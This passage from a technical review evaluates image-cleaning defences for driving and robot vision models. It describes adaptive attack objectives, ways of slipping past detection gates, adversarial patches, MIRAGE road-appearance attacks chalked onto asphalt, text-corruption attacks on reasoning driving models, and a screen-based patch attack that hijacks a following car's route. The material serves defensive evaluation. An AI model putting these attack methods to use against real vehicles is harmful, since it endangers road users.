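Training a cleaner against adaptive attacks made it far more robust, but adversarial training of the classifier itself did better in every column. The cleaner's advantage is that engineers can add it to a model without retraining the model, and can try to reuse it with others. The PGD test used the same settings as the training. Accuracy was lower under C&W, which the training had not included, so other unfamiliar attacks might lower it further.

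A driving version could replace L with the path loss L_path. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* estimates that this kind of training adds 10 to 30 times the computation of ordinary training, which would be hard to manage with several full-size cameras. Training against a weak attack can also reduce robustness. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 50% accuracy under the attack used in its original evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 32%. The same classifier with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

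Defenders may also assume that the attacker has no access to the cleaner. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this assumption in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) with eight cleaners, from simple filters and JPEG compression to diffusion models. They computed every perturbation through one public diffusion cleaner with three denoising steps, and never queried the other systems. At 4/255, the perturbations fooled the systems 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack. Choosing at random among several cleaners may therefore not help much if one perturbation works on most of them.

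The attackers in that study did know the classifier, which was the same in every system. Hiding the driving model may protect a car more than hiding the cleaner, since perturbations rarely transferred between Deng and colleagues' steering models. But developers of open-source software such as OpenPilot can't hide the model, and a manufacturer can't count on keeping it secret once attackers can buy the car and examine it. Designers who want to rely on secrecy would have to test attacks that use substitute models and attacks that query the running system. Athalye and colleagues hold that a convincing test should assume at least that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can make queries.

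A diffusion cleaner makes each attack step slow, but this limits attackers less than it seems to, because they can prepare one perturbation in advance for all frames, as Bouzidi and colleagues did. Tests of a defence that relies on the attacker being short of time should use the best perturbation that days of computing can produce.

### How to test a cleaner for a driving model

A sound test starts with a claim that others can check, such as this one with invented figures: "With changes of up to 8/255 to the front camera image, and an attacker who knows everything except the random draws, the mean path error stays below 1.2 metres. On clean frames it is 0.75 metres, compared with 0.70 without the cleaner." The designers then fix every part of the defence, including any detection threshold, before anyone designs the attack. If they change the defence afterwards, the attack has to change as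 well.

The attack should target the final path. For a reference path y, it searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

average over i of d(f(g_i(x + δ)), y),

where d is the average displacement error and i runs over the cleaner's random draws. An attack that only makes the reconstruction look bad might leave the path alone. For a planner that picks from a list of candidates, the attack needs a smooth stand-in for the choice, such as DERAIL's weighted average of the candidates. It should also try objectives that reward leaving the road or hitting another vehicle, because the choice of objective mattered so much on DiffusionDrive.

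A gate adds a complication, because the output switches abruptly when the detector's score s crosses its threshold θ. The evaluator can run two attacks for each image:

- maximise the error of f(x + δ) while keeping s(x + δ) ≤ θ, so that the image reaches the driving model uncleaned
- maximise the error of f(g(x + δ)) while keeping s(x + δ) > θ, so that the cleaner processes the image

The larger of the two errors is the one that counts. Testing only the cleaner would miss an attacker who slips past the detector.

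Evaluators should use direct gradients where they can, and BPDA or a shortened diffusion process where they can't. They should add steps and random draws until the error stops rising, then measure the final error on new draws. It also helps to include perturbations computed without the cleaner or through other cleaners, as well as attacks that only query the system, and to keep the worst result for each frame. For example, one attack might cause a 2-metre error on half of the frames and none on the rest, while a second attack does the reverse. Each averages 1 metre, but an attacker who picks the stronger one for each frame causes a 2-metre error on all of them.

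The warning signs of a failing attack on a classifier also apply to driving models, with small changes. The error under attack should never be lower than the error on the clean frame, and it should grow with the attacker's budget. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the frame with a picture of a different road, so the planned path should go almost wherever the attacker wants. If it doesn't, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons.

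Finally, the clean cost belongs beside the attacked results, measured on the same frames and with the same settings. A designer could otherwise quote protection from a strong version of the cleaner and clean accuracy from a weak one. A report on a path planner would need at least these figures:

| System | Clean frames | Defence-unaware attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | Error and collision rate | Not applicable | Error and collision rate |
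| Driving model with cleaner | Error and collision rate | Error and collision rate | Error and collision rate |
| Adversarially trained driving model | Error and collision rate | Not applicable | Error and collision rate |

For the two systems without a cleaner, the adaptive attack is the strongest attack on the model itself. The last row shows whether the same budget and training effort would have protected the model better without a second network in front of it, as they did on handwritten digits.

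## Patches, realistic scene changes and driving over time

Most of the cleaners described so far remove faint changes spread over the whole image, and most of the tests score one image at a time. But an attacker can also put a conspicuous pattern in front of the camera or alter the road itself. When a car takes a wrong action, that action also changes what its camera records next.

### Locating a patch and filling the gap

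A faint perturbation turns the image x into x + δ, whereas a patch replaces part of the image. *NAPPure* (2025), a study of purification for image classifiers, writes this as

x* = x · (1 − m) + p · m,

where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the patch's pattern.

Bouzidi and colleagues let their patches take any valid colour, so the change inside the mask can be very large, whereas a cleaner trained on faint perturbations has only learned to correct colour values by a few steps out of 255. A patch that changes a colour value by half the full range is also three times as strong as the noise added in the earlier diffusion example with a = 0.9, so its pattern stays visible and the denoiser may restore it.

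The patch also hides the scene behind it. Suppose two scenes differ only in the area the patch covers, with a pedestrian in one and empty road in the other. The attacked images are identical, so a cleaner that uses only this frame must give the same output for both, and that output is wrong for at least one. This matters less when the patch is on the back of a van and hides only paintwork than when the attacker inserts it into the camera feed, where it could hide anything.

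A patch defence has to find the patch and then mask it or fill it in. PAD looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and react differently to image compression. It refines the outline with a segmentation network and paints the region black. APEX fills the region by inpainting, which extends the surrounding texture into the gap. DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model to find the patch and restore the image.

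Like adversarial patches, road signs and advertisements on buses are compact, high-contrast and unlike their surroundings. A defence could therefore mistake a stop sign for a patch and paint over it, hiding the sign from the driving model even when there is no attack. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) shows examples from the CARLA simulator of defences missing patches and covering too much of the image. Two defences with trained patch-segmentation networks removed noisy-looking patches completely but missed a camouflage pattern resembling a mosaic of the surroundings. One of them, SAC, has a step that completes the outline of a patch, and this step covered so much of the image that it made object detection harder.

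*IAP* (2025) presents barely visible patches that got past six patch defences, including SAC and DIFFender, on an ImageNet classifier. The attacker computed the patches against the classifier alone, without adapting them to the defences. In about 70% of cases, the patch did not overlap the region that most influenced the classifier, which is where several defences search for patches.

### Realistic changes to the road

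*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* introduces MIRAGE, an attack that changes the appearance of the road while keeping the image realistic. It targets MapTR, a network that builds a map of lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings from six camera images. A planner can use this map to choose a path.

MIRAGE compresses each camera image into a grid of numbers, called a latent. It changes the latent slightly, adds noise, and has a diffusion model trained on driving scenes turn the result back into an image. The true road layout guides this model to keep the lanes in place. PGD then adjusts the latent until MapTR misses real boundaries or draws false ones. An optional term steers the changes towards a description such as "a wet road surface".

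The researchers tested each goal on 100 scenes from nuScenes and passed the attacked images through JPEG compression, a median filter and DiffPure. The table gives the average number of boundaries MapTR detected per scene.

| Goal and attack | Clean | Attacked | JPEG | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove boundaries: PGD | 8.14 | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Remove boundaries: patch | 8.14 | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
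| Remove boundaries: MIRAGE | 8.14 | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |
| Add boundaries: PGD | 8.97 | 7.15 | 8.58 | 9.20 | 8.42 |
| Add boundaries: patch | 8.97 | 8.91 | 8.97 | 8.94 | 8.96 |
| Add boundaries: MIRAGE | 8.97 | 10.89 | 10.76 | 10.29 | 9.42 |

DiffPure restored 80% of the detections that PGD had suppressed but only 33% of those that MIRAGE had suppressed. The median filter restored 81% and 36%, and JPEG restored 54% and 19%.

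A diffusion cleaner tends to remove pixel noise because such noise is unusual in photographs of roads. Shadows and wet asphalt are common in them, so the cleaner is less likely to remove those. MIRAGE also produces its images with a diffusion model trained on real driving, so they already look like the images such a cleaner would produce. If an attacker makes the change on the road itself, the camera records the scene accurately, and a faithful cleaner should preserve the change.

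Still, DiffPure removed about three quarters of the boundaries that MIRAGE had added. It does not seem to erase boundaries in general. In the patch row, the patch meant to add boundaries hardly affected the number of detections, and DiffPure left that number at 8.96. MIRAGE's false boundaries therefore seem to depend partly on fine detail that denoising smooths away.

Part of MIRAGE's success at removing boundaries may come from re-rendering the images. The table compares re-rendered images with original camera images, and Lindström and colleagues found with rendered road scenes that reconstruction alone can harm perception. In a small test on three scenes, cutting the allowed change to the latent from 0.5 to 0.08 lowered the share of boundaries removed only from 54.5% to 45.5%. Passing an unattacked image through the same diffusion model would show how much of the effect comes from the attack.

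The researchers also gave the images, without any defence, to VAD, a planner whose weights they had not used to make them, and measured how far its path moved from its path on the clean images. The images meant to remove boundaries shifted the path by an average of 0.538 metres with MIRAGE, 0.460 with PGD and 0.464 with the patch. Even the patch meant to add boundaries, which barely affected MapTR, shifted it by 0.442 metres. Much of MIRAGE's shift may therefore reflect VAD's sensitivity to any change in the image, and MIRAGE's advantage over PGD is only 0.08 metres.

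In a test on a closed road, two team members chalked the main shapes of MIRAGE's patterns onto the asphalt. One pattern made MapTR miss the central divider, and the other made it draw a pedestrian crossing and part of a boundary that did not exist. The test used coarse drawings at a single location, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work. The researchers suggest three defences, none of which involves cleaning the image: checking whether shadows match the position of the sun, comparing the cameras with LiDAR or radar, and training map networks on such scenes.

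### Attacks through text

Some newer driving models take written instructions and produce a short explanation before planning a path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, by changing capital letters, scrambling words and adding typing errors, without changing the images.

In closed-loop simulations of 50 recorded scenes, the researchers applied a new random corruption to the text each time the model ran. They counted the car's path as disturbed if, over a stretch of consecutive steps, the car was on average further from the reference path than in an uncorrupted simulation by more than a set threshold. This happened in 72% of simulations with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. Simulations also differ by chance, so a second uncorrupted simulation might sometimes have met this criterion too.

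The one defence Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested converts the text to lower case, strips symbols and matches misspelled words to a small vocabulary. In open-loop tests on Alpamayo 1, where the model's output does not affect later inputs, the defence cut the success rate of attacks on the overall explanation from 83.6% to 42.8%. They acknowledge that it does not cover adaptive attacks or attacks on images. An image cleaner, in turn, does not stop corrupted text from reaching the driving model.

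### Why errors on single frames do not settle safety

A wrong action changes every image that follows, as Goff and colleagues point out. Let e_t be the car's sideways offset from its lane centre at frame t. Suppose the driving model corrects a fraction k of the offset in each frame, while an attack adds an error u:

e_{t+1} = (1 − k) · e_t + u.

The offset then levels off at u/k, which is 10 centimetres when u = 1 centimetre and k = 0.1. When the attack stops, the offset halves in about seven frames, or a third of a second at 20 frames a second. With k = 0.02, the same attack pushes the car 50 centimetres off centre, and the offset takes 1.7 seconds to halve. A test on single frames can measure u but not k, which may fall as the car drifts into situations its training did not cover.

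Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how long an attack's effects last in robot manipulation, not driving. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, turned camera images and an instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The researchers placed a patch over 5% of each image, removed it after a set time, and let the model continue for the remaining steps, which is equivalent to switching on a perfect cleaner late.

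For comparison, they also used a patch of random colours, and they added errors directly to the arm's movements. These errors were as large as those the adversarial patch caused, but pointed in either random directions or one fixed direction. The table shows how often the robot completed a long task after the disturbance ended.

| Disturbance ended | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Random-direction errors | Fixed-direction errors |
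|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the patch first affected actions | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 0.4 seconds later | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.8 seconds later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 seconds later | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

Without any disturbance, the robot completed every task in this comparison. It had much more trouble recovering from the adversarial patch than from errors of the same size, so the average size of a model's errors is a poor guide to their lasting effect. No object left the workspace, and every failure happened because the robot ran out of steps, so it might have recovered more often with more time. A car may have less time to recover, for example when another vehicle is approaching.

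Wu and colleagues also trained the model on states the attack had produced and switched to the retrained version while the patch was still visible. Success on long tasks was 47.4% when they switched after 0.4 seconds and 20.5% after 2 seconds, compared with 7.7% without retraining. Ordinary training on attacked images worked about as well. Timing made a larger difference than the choice of training method, which matters for any gate that waits for several suspicious frames before cleaning.

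### RECLAIM: repairing images while a robot moves

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested a patch defence over whole tasks, again with a simulated robot arm. RECLAIM finds regions that attract an unusual share of the model's attention, after discounting the areas where the arm and gripper should appear. It then tries local edits such as grey fill, blur and inpainting. It chooses an edit that draws attention away from the region, preferring one that also makes the model's next action more certain. It chooses again every 20 steps and normally keeps the same edit in between.

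One attack cut task success from 68.8% to zero. RECLAIM restored it to 52.9%, and PAD to 40.8%. The researchers generated the patches beforehand without targeting RECLAIM, so an attacker who did target it might do better. An attacker could also use a patch like those in *IAP*, which often lie outside the regions that attract the most attention.

On clean images, RECLAIM lowered overall success only slightly, to 67.5%, but success on long tasks fell from 50% to 30%. That is a difference of only four runs out of 20, but long-task success also fell by 25 percentage points with harmless grey or scrambled patches, in 60 runs each. Longer tasks give a bad edit more chances to cause a failure, and driving is also a long task.

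Some of these edits changed real parts of the scene. RECLAIM altered 6.9% of the image on average and covered 79% of the patch. Patches of the same size took up 5% of the image in Wu and colleagues' tests. If that was also true here, about two fifths of the altered area was outside the patch.

RECLAIM relies on knowing where the robot's own arm is. A driving model needs to attend to other vehicles, whose positions it does not know in advance, and an attacker may put a patch on one of them. Speed is also a problem. RECLAIM took 0.55 seconds per step on average, but 5.9 seconds when it made a new choice, during which a car at 50 km/h would cover about 80 metres.

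### Closed-loop evidence from driving

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the only published closed-loop driving test of an image-cleaning defence. In the attack, called JackZebra, a car with a screen on its back drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. The attacker's car has patches for five steering directions. It tracks the victim's response with a rear camera and displays whichever patch will steer the victim towards a destination the attacker has chosen. In CARLA, the attack diverted the victim on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving models.

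The defence was local gradient smoothing, a filter that blurs regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, rather than a reconstruction network. On 14 short routes with the driving model TCP, the filter reduced successful hijacks from 13 to 9. In the four hijacks it prevented, the car still followed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away near the end. Four changes in the same direction are weak evidence, since chance alone would make all four go the same way one time in eight.

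Partial cleaning is less useful here because the attacker can see how the victim's car responds. If the filter weakens the response to one patch, the attacker's car can display another that causes a sharper turn. A test on single images would not show this. Sun and colleagues do not report how the filter affects driving without an attack, or results for patches designed to survive it. After filtering, the contrast between neighbouring pixels was still 10.3 times as strong in the patch as in its surroundings.

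### Delay and flicker

The filter added 10.7 milliseconds per frame, well within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 frames a second. Sun and colleagues put DiffPure at about 200 milliseconds, or four frames. With a cleaner this slow, the car steers by an old image. If the image is d frames old, the car corrects the offset it had d frames ago:

e_{t+1} = e_t − k · e_{t−d}.

This stays stable only while k < 2 · sin(π / (4d + 2)). For k = 0.1, the longest stable delay is 15 frames, or 0.75 seconds. A delay of four frames would hardly matter. NADD took 1.08 seconds to process a small image, and with that delay the car would swing further and further from side to side even without an attack. Engineers could make the corrections gentler by reducing k, but this would increase the lasting offset u/k that an attack can cause. Real cars also have heading and speed to control, so the exact limits would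 differ.

Flicker, the small differences between a cleaner's reconstructions of successive frames, should affect lane position less than a constant error does. With k = 0.1, random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per frame typically cause an offset of 2.3 centimetres, compared with 10 centimetres for a constant error of 1 centimetre. Flicker matters more for speed estimates, where a constant distance error would cancel out. Suppose a model estimates how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing from two frames taken 0.05 seconds apart. If each distance has an independent random error of 10 centimetres, the typical speed error is √2 × 0.1 / 0.05, or 2.8 metres per second. Using more frames reduces this error but makes the model slower to react when the car ahead brakes.

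RECLAIM provides indirect evidence that consistency between frames matters. When Zhu and colleagues removed its memory, so that it chose a new edit at every step, success fell from 52.9% to 4.2%. Its edits also matched the patch's position much less closely, so flicker cannot explain the whole drop. A diffusion cleaner could reduce flicker by using the same random noise for successive frames. However, an attacker could then fit a perturbation to that fixed noise, and the cleaner's mistakes would be more likely to persist from frame to frame.
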